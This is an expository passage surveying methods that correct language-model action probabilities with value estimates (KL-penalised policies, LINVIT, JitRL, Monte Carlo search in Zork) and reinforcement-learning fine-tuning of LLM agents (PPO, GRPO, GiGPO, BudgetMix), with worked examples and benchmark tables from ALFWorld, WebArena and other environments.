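Most of the harnesses discussed so far give the model past results as text and rely on it to use them to choose better actions. A program can do this instead by keeping a value estimate, Q, for each action and using it to raise or lower the probability that the language model gave the action. If the model tends to take a towel when the task calls for a cloth, a high enough Q for the cloth outweighs that tendency, even if the model never identifies the error.

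Methods of this kind often do much better than the same language model acting alone. But some of them don't learn from experience, and most of the others learn only the value estimates and keep the language model frozen.

### From word probabilities to action probabilities

Before a program can correct the probability of an action, it has to get one from the model. Instead of multiplying a command's token probabilities, programs usually add up their logarithms, which avoids very small numbers. For an action a with tokens w₁ to w_N in situation s, the total is

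log P(a | s) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | s, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A softmax then turns these totals into a policy by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all candidates.

In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this method in the cooking game *Overcooked* and noticed that it puts long actions at a disadvantage. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so "pick up the tomato" tends to score lower than "serve the dish", even when picking up the tomato is the right move.

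Suppose the four-word action has a total of −5.0 and the three-word action a total of −4.5. The softmax gives the longer action a probability of 38%. Word normalisation divides each total by the number of words, giving −1.25 and −1.5, which raises the longer action's probability to 56%.

Tan and colleagues found that dividing an action's log probability by its number of tokens overcorrects. In their game, the model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The probability of "ch" is usually below 20%, but "op" follows with a probability of 90% to 99% because no other word in the description starts with "ch". If the two probabilities are 10% and 95%, the whole word has a probability of 9.5%. Averaging the logarithms over the two tokens raises this to about 31%, so chopping looks three times as probable just because the model's vocabulary splits the word.

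Word normalisation also makes the policy more random, even between actions of equal length. Two four-word actions with totals of −5 and −9 have probabilities of 98% and 2% before normalisation, but 73% and 27% after it.

A model's prior over actions also depends partly on wording, which is one more reason to correct it with evidence about the actions' results. Leaving out "the" in "pick up the tomato" made the word "tomato" extremely improbable, and Tan and colleagues recommend repeating a noun in the description to make actions that contain it more probable.

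Some later methods avoid the length problem by numbering the candidates and reading the probability of each number. If a provider hides token probabilities, the harness can instead prompt the model for its confidence in each action.

### How much should the values count?

The program now has a prior p(a) and a value estimate Q(a) for each action. Always choosing the action with the highest Q would throw the prior away, which is unwise while the estimates rest on only a few attempts. A KL penalty provides a compromise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a new policy π has moved from the prior:

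KL(π ‖ p) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as π shifts probability to actions that the prior considers improbable. The program looks for the policy that maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ p)

where λ sets the price of disagreeing with the model. To find the maximum, add a term μ(Σₐ π(a) − 1), which makes the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero:

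Q(a) − λ (log π(a) − log p(a) + 1) + μ = 0

Solving for log π(a) gives log p(a) + Q(a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action. The best policy is therefore

π(a) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions. Each action keeps its prior probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value.

Here is the result for three actions when only taking the cloth has any value:

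| Action | Prior | Q | Policy at λ = 0.5 | Policy at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the towel | 70% | 0 | 31% | 62% |
| Take the cloth | 20% | 1 | 65% | 29% |
| Open the drawer | 10% | 0 | 4% | 9% |

At λ = 0.5, keeping the prior unchanged scores 0.20 on value minus penalty. Always taking the cloth also scores about 0.20, because the large penalty offsets most of the gain. The policy in the table scores 0.41.

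The formula also shows how hard it is to correct a confident mistake. If the model gives a wrong action 90% probability and the right one 1%, the right action's Q must be 4.5λ higher for the two to become equally likely. If the prior gives an action zero probability, no value estimate can raise it, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

### LINVIT, and the simpler method in the experiments

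Zhang and colleagues used the KL penalty in LINVIT (Language-INtegrated Value Iteration), the algorithm that they motivated by saying that language models cannot modify their policies in response to feedback. It repeats three steps:

1. Count. The algorithm records how often each action in each situation led to each next situation, and uses these counts to estimate the probabilities of the outcomes. Rarely tried actions get a large uncertainty term.
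2. Estimate values. Working backwards from the end of the episode, it calculates an optimistic Q, which adds the uncertainty term, and a pessimistic Q, which subtracts it. Both include the KL penalty for moving away from the language model's prior.
3. Act. It mostly follows the policy p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z with the optimistic Q. In an episode of H steps, it departs from this policy with probability 1/H at each step and takes the action whose two estimates are furthest apart.

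Experience updates the counts and values but not the language model. The algorithm also handles exploration, so it does not matter if the model tends to settle on an action early.

Zhang and colleagues prove that LINVIT eventually gets as close as desired to the best policy. They say the number of episodes it needs is proportional to the KL divergence between the best policy and the prior. The printed theorem omits the divergence, but this relationship follows from the bound in the proof. Suppose exactly one action is right at each of ten steps. If the model gives that action a 50% probability every time, the divergence is 10 × ln 2, or about 7. If the model gives it only 5%, the divergence is about 30, so LINVIT needs roughly four times as many episodes.

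The guarantee does little to predict the actual number of episodes, because it also grows with the sixth power of the number of steps and the fourth power of the number of actions. With 50 steps and 10 actions, the product of these two factors alone is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

The experiments use a much simpler version called SLINVIT. It drops the counts and the uncertainty terms and looks a few steps ahead instead. For a plan of N actions, it calculates

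V̂(situation after the plan) + λ Σ p(action | situation)

where V̂ is an estimate of how good the resulting situation is and the sum runs over the plan's actions. The formula adds plain probabilities, while the KL penalty uses their logarithms. An action with a prior of 0.1% instead of 50% costs a plan about 6.2λ on the logarithmic scale but only 0.5λ here. SLINVIT can therefore overrule the language model more easily, but the proof for LINVIT doesn't cover it.

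In ALFWorld, SLINVIT looks two steps ahead. With three suggestions per step, it tries all nine two-step plans in copies of the environment and carries out the best one. A short program calculates V̂ as the share of the task's conditions that are currently met, such as whether the agent has the right object. The language model writes one program for each type of task in advance, and a person checks it once before the tests. If the task is to put a clean cloth on the countertop and the model suggests taking a towel, the search can reject that action because it brings the agent no closer to the goal.

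Zhang and colleagues compared SLINVIT with other methods on the 134 test tasks. All except BUTLER used GPT-3.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| BUTLER (small trained agent) | 37.0% |
| ReAct (writes thoughts between actions) | 61.9% |
| AdaPlanner (revises its plan after feedback) | 91.8% |
| Reflexion (retries with written reflections) | 92.5% |
| SLINVIT | 97.0% |

SLINVIT solved 130 tasks and Reflexion solved 124. Shinn and colleagues had reported 130 for Reflexion after up to 12 rounds of retries, so the table is weak evidence that SLINVIT eventually solves more tasks. Zhang and colleagues also report that SLINVIT needed fewer interactions with the environment. But SLINVIT could test plans in copies of the room and had a human-checked measure of progress, and an agent in a real kitchen would normally have neither.

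In InterCode, where the model writes database queries or shell commands, progress can't be measured with a simple list of conditions. SLINVIT instead estimates V̂ by having GPT-3.5 continue the task from each situation to the end and recording the reward. It solved 70.6% of the database tasks, compared with 58.7% for ReAct. Much of this advantage depends on having enough samples. With a limit of 10 per episode, the two methods were practically equal, at 52.8% and 52.6%. With 30, SLINVIT led by 64.0% to 53.7%.

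SLINVIT starts every task with the same prior and the same way of calculating V̂, so neither the model nor the value function learns from one task to the next. The results show that looking ahead with a good measure of progress works better than acting directly, but they don't show that the agent improves with experience, which is what LINVIT's counts are for.

### Learning the value of a few suggestions

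*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns its values from practice. At each step, a frozen language model suggests k actions, usually five. A small network estimates Q for each suggestion, and the harness picks one using a softmax over Q/λ. An action suggested three times counts three times in the softmax, so the language model's prior affects the choice. As k grows, the probability of choosing action a approaches p(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where p(a) is the prior probability of a and Z is the normalizing constant.

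The network learns from the rewards by Q-learning, but it estimates the value of each new state using only the actions that the language model suggests there. ALFWorld can offer up to 50 actions at a step, so limiting the choice to five makes the learning problem much smaller.

The drawback of this saving is that a good action may not be among the suggestions. An action with a prior of 5% has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, probability of appearing at least once among five suggestions. The rest of the time, the network cannot choose it, however high its Q. If a task needs three such actions in a row, each will be available when needed only about 1% of the time. Asking for 15 suggestions would raise the probability for a single action to 54%.

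More suggestions aren't always better, though. In tests on ALFWorld's pick-and-place tasks, scores often rose when the number of suggestions increased from 5 to 10, then fell at 15. Yan and colleagues think that longer lists contain actions that were rare in the network's training data, so its estimates for them are unreliable. Even a few overestimates can lead to poor choices, because the softmax favours the actions with the highest Q.

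One test of where the learning had taken place was to keep the trained network and replace the language model. The network had been trained on recorded play, with suggestions from Qwen-1.5 7B. The table shows scores with one suggestion, which leaves the network nothing to choose from, and with five.

| Model making the suggestions | Training tasks, one suggestion | Training tasks, five | New tasks, one suggestion | New tasks, five |
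|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Llama 3 8B was not used during training, yet its score rose from 0.04 to 0.85 when the network chose among its suggestions, so what the system had learned was in the network. The network can only choose well if the suggestions include a good action, which explains the low scores of Qwen-1.5 4B.

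The method's best-known result, that it needs at least 90% less data, comes from a single task, making a salad in *Overcooked*. A standard method that learned from recorded play without suggestions scored 0.32 with up to 12,000 recorded steps, which means it chopped the vegetables but never delivered the salad. With suggestions, the same method scored 1.01 with 1,000 steps. Without suggestions, however, it reached 1.33 with 24,000 steps, the highest score in the comparison. Yan and colleagues did not report a result with suggestions for more than 4,000 steps, so it is unclear whether the shorter list of actions would eventually limit the agent's score.

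### A language model as its own critic

A program can also get its values from the language model. In Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, the "actor" suggests actions and the "critic" evaluates them, and a language model plays both roles. For each suggestion, the model first imagines the next few steps. The harness then reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the words "GOOD" and "BAD" as a verdict, and calculates

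Q = log(P(GOOD) / P(BAD))

The new policy is again proportional to p(a) exp(Q/λ), and the harness takes the most probable action. At λ = 1, the formula multiplies each action's prior probability by the ratio of its "GOOD" probability to its "BAD" probability. Suppose the model initially gives the towel 70%, the cloth 20% and the drawer 10%. It then rates the towel "GOOD" with a probability of 20%, the cloth with 80% and the drawer with 50%, and "BAD" otherwise. The ratios are 0.25, 4 and 1, so after normalization the cloth's probability rises from 20% to 74%.

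Correcting the probabilities of candidate actions with learned values can help if a model recognises a good action more reliably than it proposes one. Dong and colleagues report that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 with ReAct on several difficult tasks.

But this system doesn't learn from repeated attempts, because the agent gets only one try at each task. Feedback from earlier steps can influence the verdicts, since the model receives the history and writes short comments on whether its previous actions were good. The values still depend on the model's existing information about the environment. If a microwave works only after the player unplugs the toaster, a model without that information will predict a hot potato and label the wrong action "GOOD". Klissarov and colleagues found that GPT-4o never correctly predicted the next observation in NetHack, so predicted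 steps are a poor source of values in a game like that.

### Searching for values in Zork

Tree search takes its values from the real game, by playing many possible continuations before each move. Shi, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents*, combined it with GPT-3.5 in nine text adventures from the Jericho collection. During the search, the program picks the action with the highest

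Q(s, a) + C · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average reward that followed the action in the search so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, N(s, a) is the number of times the search tried the action there, and C is a constant. The prior strongly influences which actions the search tries early. As N(s, a) grows, the prior matters less and Q becomes the main influence. When the search ends, the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

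Tree search uses the prior to choose which actions to explore, whereas the KL formula with a fixed λ gives the prior its full weight however much evidence there is. Shi and colleagues also prevent the model from ruling out any action. They assign a log-probability of −10 to actions missing from the model's top answers, then divide all the log-probabilities by 5 before applying the softmax. A missing action therefore still gets about a seventh of the weight of an action to which the model assigns a probability of 1.

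GPT-3.5 scored 0 points in *Zork I* when it acted directly, and 5 when it could write reflections and try again. When it used the search, it averaged 48.7 points with reflections and 38.3 without them, so reflections improved the search more than they improved direct play.

An early decision in the game shows why. The player can open a trapdoor, which earns points at once but leads into the dark, where the player soon dies. Taking a lantern earns nothing immediately. Without reflections, the search gave the trapdoor a Q value of 13.0 and the lantern 12.7, so the agent opened the trapdoor. With reflections, the model wrote after a death that the player needs a light source before entering dark areas. The harness added this comment to the prompt for later rounds of the search, which changed the prior. The search then tried the lantern 252 times and the trapdoor 21 times, and gave them Q values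 of 14.3 and 4.4, respectively.

The system learns without changing the model's weights. The search collects values and visit counts, and the comments change the model's suggestions through the prompt. But the comparison with direct play is uneven, because the agent tried actions from this one room 350 times before making its actual move, and each time it could die and start again from the same point. This is like playing *Zork* with unlimited saved games, an advantage that an agent sending emails or deleting files doesn't have.

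### Changing the model's scores with past experience

JitRL avoids the need for copies by learning from complete past episodes. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the makers of *Learn2Play Bench*, apply the KL formula directly to the scores (called logits) that a language model gives the candidate actions before the softmax. If z is the original score, the new one is

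z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β A(s, a)

where β is 1/λ and A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the average in that situation. Adding βA to a score multiplies the action's probability by exp(βA) before the probabilities are rescaled, so this is the same policy as before. Subtracting V(s) makes no difference to the result, because it lowers every action's score equally.

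The system gets its values from a memory of past steps:

1. After each episode, a language model reads the whole trajectory and scores every step. On websites, the scale runs from −3 for a clearly harmful action to +3 for a clearly useful one.
2. The harness adds up the scores from each step to the end of the episode, with later ones counting less, and stores the total with the situation and the action.
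3. In a new situation, it looks up similar past situations, normally ten. V is the average total over all of them, and Q is the average over those in which the agent took the action in question.
4. It divides the advantages by the largest one, ignoring signs, adds them to the model's scores and samples an action.

Suppose the agent is holding a dirty cloth away from the sink, and the memory contains four similar moments. The agent tried to clean the cloth on the spot three times, with a total of 0 each time, and went to the sink once, with a total of 1. The average is 0.25, so the advantages are −0.25 for cleaning on the spot and 0.75 for going to the sink, or −0.33 and 1 after the division. If the model originally assigns a 20% probability to going to the sink, the correction raises it to 49% at β = 1 and 78% at β = 2, without the model having to identify or interpret the earlier failures.

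If the memory contains two actions equally often, the division in step 4 always makes their adjusted advantages +1 and −1, whether their average totals differ by 10 points or by 0.01. In a bandit problem with noisy rewards, a difference due only to noise would therefore change the policy as much as a real one.

The harness also controls exploration. If an action doesn't appear in the retrieved memories, the harness sets its Q to the average value plus a bonus with a fixed probability, and to 0 otherwise. The bonus shrinks as the number of similar situations found grows. Li and colleagues set the probability to 65% in text games but only 5% on websites.

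They tested JitRL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on three text games and on WebArena, a collection of working websites. The agent played each game for 50 episodes and had five attempts at each WebArena task.

| Method | *Zork I*, average score | *Zork I*, last episode | WebArena, average success | WebArena, last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 8.5 | 10 | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| Raw histories in the prompt | 22.9 | 25 | 41.4% | 43.0% |
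| Reflexion | 26.1 | 35 | 41.1% | 42.1% |
| EvoTest | 46.8 | 54 | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| JitRL | 53.0 | 69 | 47.0% | 51.4% |

JitRL's last attempts went better than its average attempts and better than the same number of attempts without memory, so the system as a whole learned from experience. In one example from *Zork I*, the player is in a room with a deafening noise, and saying "echo" quiets it. The model's score was 0.92 for taking a platinum bar and 0.30 for saying "echo". The correction changed these scores to 0.42 and 1.50. Counting only these two actions, the probability of "echo" rose from 35% to 75%.

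### Is it the correction or the information?

JitRL differs from the other methods in both what it stores and how it uses those memories. To separate the effects of these two differences, Li and colleagues retrieved the same memories but put them in the prompt instead of using them to change the scores.

| WebArena site | No memory | Same memories in the prompt | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
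| Shop administration | 39.5% | 48.4% | 52.3% |
| Reddit-style forum | 39.6% | 54.6% | 57.6% |

Correcting the scores worked better on both sites, but the prompt alone accounted for 69% of the improvement on the first and 83% on the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently use most of the information when given it as text. This experiment is some of the best evidence on how much performance is lost when a model acts directly. It suggests that the loss is modest for a fairly recent model if the harness has already selected the relevant experience and estimated how useful each step was.

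That preparation includes credit assignment, which a language model does in JitRL by scoring the steps of a finished episode. If it scores a good step too low, the values will be wrong and the correction will push the agent away from a good action. Li and colleagues prove that the correction is the best possible one for a given set of advantages, and that the advantages approach their true values with enough experience. The second proof assumes that stored totals are right on average and that the agent tries every action repeatedly in similar situations, but neither assumption is safe in a five-attempt test.

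The comparison with fine-tuning also needs care because the paper's main figures come from systems with different models and practice tasks. JitRL scored 60.0% using Gemini 2.5 Flash and could practise on the test tasks. WebRL, which changes a model's weights through reinforcement learning, scored 46.1% using Llama 3.1 70B after training on other tasks. When both used the Llama model and practised only on other tasks, WebRL scored 46.1% and JitRL 40.9%. In that comparison, JitRL cost about $200 and WebRL about $9,900.

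JitRL's 40.9% is still a large improvement on the 12.7% of tasks that Llama 3.1 70B solved without help. The stored values must have helped on tasks the agent had never attempted, so the system was not just replaying solutions. Value estimates also seem to need less experience than weight changes. In *Zork I*, with Qwen3-32B, JitRL averaged 42.1 points over 50 episodes, while the best of seven fine-tuning set-ups averaged 40.7 and used 3,200 episodes.

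### Switching instead of mixing

A harness can also leave the language model's policy unchanged and let another algorithm choose some of the actions. In the five-button game, a model that gets stuck on a worse button loses an average of 0.2 points per round, or 100 points over 500 rounds. If the harness switches to the bandit algorithm UCB after 50 rounds, the model loses only 10 points before the switch, and UCB can start from the rewards already collected.

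The best time to switch depends on how good the model's prior is, which isn't known in advance. The harness can treat the choice between the model and UCB as another bandit problem, with "follow the model" and "follow UCB" as the two arms, and favour whichever has earned more reward. This works best when the options have meaningful names and the model's early choices are better than random. Switching only limits the damage when the model uses rewards badly, and does not improve how the model uses them.

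### When the prior learns as well

All the methods so far depend on the language model to suggest the right action, or at least to give it some probability. A follow-up paper, *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Yan, Ou and colleagues, 2025), addresses this limitation by changing both the values and the model.

The values come from a memory table that stores, for each situation and action, the highest total reward that ever followed. To estimate Q for a new case, the harness finds the most similar entries and averages their values, giving closer matches more weight. It also periodically retrains the language model on the stored actions, weighting each in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a constant that works like λ. At τ = 0.5, an action with a value of 1 gets about seven times the weight of an action with a value of 0.

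Storing the highest reward suits games in which the same action always has the same result, because one success proves that an action can work. It would fail in a bandit problem such as the five-button game, where every button would soon have given a reward at least once and the table would rate them all at 1.

Yan and colleagues report improvements of more than 40% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and more than 75% on new ones with a system that retrains the model itself on the results of its actions. Retraining can make the model more likely to suggest a useful action, which a value estimate alone cannot do. If it raises the action's prior probability from 5% to 30%, the chance that the action appears among five suggestions rises from 23% to 83%.

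## What does fine-tuning on reward change?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it does not necessarily make the model better at learning from feedback. It may only store the rules of one environment, or it may change how the model reacts to a failed action, which would also help in environments it wasn't trained on.

### One training step

Suppose a model attempts the cloth task eight times and succeeds twice. One step of training then goes roughly like this:

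1. Act. The model picks its actions at random according to its own probabilities, so the eight attempts differ.
2. Collect the return. The two successful attempts have a total reward of 1 and the other six have 0.
3. Compute an advantage for each action, a number for how much better things went than expected.
4. Update the weights slightly, so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable.
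5. Repeat with fresh attempts by the updated model.

The two most common algorithms differ mainly in step 3. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i has return Rᵢ, every action in it gets the advantage

A = (Rᵢ − mean return) / (standard deviation of the returns)

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every action in a successful attempt gets +1.73 and every action in a failed one gets −0.58. Even a pointless visit to a drawer gets +1.73 if the attempt succeeded.

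PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a value function V(s) alongside the model to predict future reward from each situation. If the value function predicts 0.2 before the model opens a cabinet and 0.5 once the cloth is in sight, opening the cabinet gets an advantage of about +0.3, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This can single out a useful step, but only if the predictions are good. The value function also takes extra memory and training. GRPO avoids this by comparing several attempts at the same task.

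Both algorithms limit how far one step can move the model. They divide an action's new probability by its old one and stop rewarding changes beyond a set ratio, often 1.2. So an action that starts at 20% gets no further reward for increasing once it reaches 24%. Many versions also add a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

Under GRPO, a model also learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, because their returns are equal and every advantage is zero. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight 92% of the time. Training on reward strengthens what a model already does occasionally, so its success depends heavily on the model's prior and on exploration.

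### Two early demonstrations

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters, and called the method GLAM. The environment, BabyAI-Text, describes a small grid room in words and accepts six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". The tasks included going to an object, putting one object next to another and unlocking a door with the right key.

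The model's success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. Nearly the same network without the language training was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, so the language training made the learning possible. It also helped the model ignore useless commands. Adding "sleep", "do nothing" and "think" to the list slowed the other agents but not this model.

Carta and colleagues then changed the environment without training the model further. New object names made no difference, and invented ones such as "faze dax" lowered success by only 13%. The model had evidently learned how the descriptions relate to positions in the room. But when they replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success dropped to 12%. With the environment in French, the model reached the named object 2% of the time, while a random agent reached it 30% of the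 time.

On the task of going to an object, the model trained on reward succeeded 82% of the time. A copy trained to imitate a program that always succeeded did so 73% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. One possible reason for the gap is that the program never made mistakes, so the copy's training data contained no examples of recovering from them.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues trained a larger model, LLaMA-7B, with PPO. Their method, TWOSOME, keeps the original weights fixed and trains about 4.2 million added ones, so training fits on a single graphics card. The model made salads in *Overcooked* and did household tasks in VirtualHome, another simulated home. The table compares its success rates with those of a small network that learned from scratch.

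| Task | LLaMA-7B before training | LLaMA-7B after training | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Heating a pancake | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Snacks in front of the TV | 45% | 100% | 33% |

Some of these tasks have a rule that can't be inferred from common sense. In the second salad task, each cutting board holds only one item, but the untrained model tends to put the lettuce on a board that already has a tomato on it. In the TV task, an agent carrying both chips and milk has no free hand, so it has to put something down before it can switch on the TV. Training on rewards alone corrected these errors.

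LLaMA-7B needed about 10,000 steps of practice for the first salad and 80,000 for the second. The small network needed more than 500,000 for the second and learned a less efficient way of making both. On the household tasks, it learned nothing until Tan and colleagues removed irrelevant actions from its list. They note, however, that the small network is far faster and cheaper to train, because each step of the language model takes much more computation.

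The trained models were tested on eight tasks that were new to them. When the task was to heat a pizza or a hamburger instead of a pancake, success rates were 64% to 85% before training and 100% after. The success rate on laundry rose from 35% to 100%.

The model trained to heat pancakes succeeded at the TV task 97% of the time. The paper lists the untrained model's success rate on that task as 4% beside this result but 45% in its main results, so the improvement is large with either baseline. In the reverse test, the model trained on the TV task heated the pancake 77% of the time. That is better than the 66% baseline listed beside it but no better than the 81% in the main results, so training on the TV task may not have helped with the pancake task.

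### What training did to greediness and copying

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* tested whether training fixes the failures it found in Gemma 2. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter models played bandit games drawn from a pool of 512, writing out their reasoning before each choice. Training rewarded the reasoning together with the choice. A reply with no valid action received a 5-point penalty.

Training lowered the regret of both models and eventually made the smaller one less greedy. After 10,000 updates, the smaller model tried fewer of the 10 buttons than before training. After 30,000, it tried about 12 percentage points more, but still left nearly half untried.

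Fine-tuning also reduced frequency bias. In histories with up to ten repetitions of the same press, the smaller model's share of choices that went to the most common button fell from 70% to 35%. Choices that were neither the best nor the most common in the history rose from 8% to 35%. That leaves a rise from about 22% to 30% for the best button, so the model used the rewards only a little better. With many repetitions, the bias remained strong.

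The evidence for what fine-tuning changes is weakest for the gap between knowing the right action and taking it. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows this gap, but they measured it only in the 27-billion-parameter model before training.

They tried several ways of adding exploration, including a random choice 10% of the time, shuffled button names, a summary of past results, a request to correct the first answer, and a majority vote among 16 answers. Having the harness press every button once still helped most. Among the changes to training, an extra point for pressing a button not yet tried in the current game raised coverage from 50% to 70% and brought regret closer to UCB's. This reward encourages exploration, as UCB's bonus does automatically, but it applies only to the first press of each button. It doesn't encourage the model to return to a good button that gave poor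 results at first.

Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched the untrained model that used it. Doubling the space for reasoning from 256 to 512 tokens raised the smaller model to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model.

Imitation worked even better here than fine-tuning on reward. Models that copied 32,000 games played by UCB ended up with about the same regret as UCB. This fits Ortega and colleagues' account, in which imitation goes wrong when the expert knows something the imitator can't see. UCB bases every choice on the rewards in the record, which the imitator also sees.

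Training on reward also helped outside bandits. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, it raised the smaller model's average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing almost every game to drawing. But the prompt listed the legal moves. Without that list, the average against the random player reached only 0.45.

### One reward for a long episode

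Bandit games avoid the problem of credit assignment, but a household task may give a single reward after 30 steps.

Suppose a model succeeds about half the time, and a better choice at one step would raise its chance of success by 2 percentage points. Each attempt scores either 0 or 1, so an effect this small is hard to distinguish from luck. The model would need about 1,250 attempts with each choice before the difference in success rate was as large as its typical random error. If the better choice raised the chance by 50 points, two attempts with each would be enough.

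The simplest approach is to accept this noise and credit every step with the episode's total reward. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters this way on two grid games. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a 4 × 4 sheet of ice with holes in it, the model's average score rose from −0.16 to 0.57, above the 0.38 of a 72-billion-parameter model without this training. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and an invalid command loses 0.5, so the negative starting score shows that part of the gain came simply from writing valid commands.

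Results in the other game, Snake, depended heavily on luck. The average over eight training runs rose from −2.6 to −1.5, but the best run reached 0.45 and others barely improved. A small network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 4.6. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that the model explored too little and that crediting every step equally obscured which steps mattered.

Several newer methods divide the credit more finely:

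- GiGPO looks for moments when different attempts reached the same situation, and compares what they did next. If four attempts all held a dirty cloth at the countertop, the ones that then went to the sink can be compared with the ones that didn't.
- Tree-GRPO starts new branches partway through an attempt. The branches share their early steps, so a difference in outcome must come from the later ones.
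- SPA-RL splits the final reward into estimated contributions from each step.

GiGPO clearly outperforms GRPO in WebShop, the simulated online shop. With Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO succeeded in 73% to 75% of cases, depending on the version, while GRPO succeeded in 66%. But GiGPO's comparisons require situations that recur, and a long programming task may never reach the same state twice.

### Better recovery, but not better moves

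Because a single final reward gives so little information about individual steps, training on it may improve whole episodes without improving the typical step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern.

One study compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training by sampling 16 actions from each version in the same situations. Single actions could be scored in two environments. In a frozen-lake game, the study could calculate the true value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, where the model revises a program over several turns, it ran each draft of the program on a set of tests.

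The trained model's actions were better in only 43% of situations on the lake and 47% in programming. The picture reversed when Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before the choice:

| | Frozen lake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's action was better, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model's action was better, after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Untrained model went on to succeed after an error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
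| Trained model went on to succeed after an error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that training on reward changes how a model responds to feedback. If the model had only learned more about the environment, it should also have chosen better in ordinary situations. The trained model may be better at working out what went wrong, or it may just be less likely to copy the mistake in its prompt. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason with reinforcement learning were not affected by errors planted in their records, which makes the second explanation plausible. Repeating the test without the environment's responses would help distinguish between the two explanations.

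A model that is good at recovering needs enough turns to do so, so Zhu and colleagues varied the number of turns allowed. The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B on a test of calling software tools (BFCL) and one of writing database queries (InterCode-SQL). It gives the number of tasks the model solved in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them.

| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with varied limits |
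|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 30.3% / 61.6% | 28.7% / 72.4% | 37.6% / 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% / 48.3% | 29.2% / 59.0% | 38.1% / 61.2% |
| BFCL | 3.0% / 26.4% | 2.5% / 30.2% | 8.5% / 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% / 33.5% | 23.1% / 46.0% | 28.9% / 47.5% |

Ordinary GRPO training helped on every kind of task when the model had all its turns. When it had only a quarter of them, the training didn't help on any and did some harm in programming. During training on the programming tasks, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33 while the quality of single steps fell by 0.10. This makes sense because a careless first draft doesn't lower the reward if the model fixes it in the nine turns that remain. But an agent that sends payments or deletes files may not be able to correct its mistakes.

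The last column shows a simple remedy, which Zhu and colleagues call BudgetMix. Each training task has a random turn limit between 10% and 100% of the maximum. The prompt states the limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns gets no reward. Training therefore favors good choices early on, and the model performs no worse when it has plenty of turns.

Assigning credit more finely was a less reliable remedy. With a quarter of the turns available, GiGPO and PPO both raised success on the lake to about 38%. In the tool-calling test, they reached only 3.4% and 4.2%. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model and all the turns available, GiGPO reached 71.5% on the lake, compared with 78.0% for GRPO.

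### Rewarding a model for finding something new

All these methods need an occasional success to learn from. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim et al., 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld in which successes were too rare. The task is to turn on a red light bulb, which is in another room. The model tries to focus on the bulb from the room it is already in, and fails. Under GRPO, it keeps doing this as training continues, because a low score doesn't indicate that it should look elsewhere.

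Training can even leave a model stuck in the loops described earlier. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows one trained agent in ALFWorld repeating an invalid action until it runs out of steps, and another walking back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

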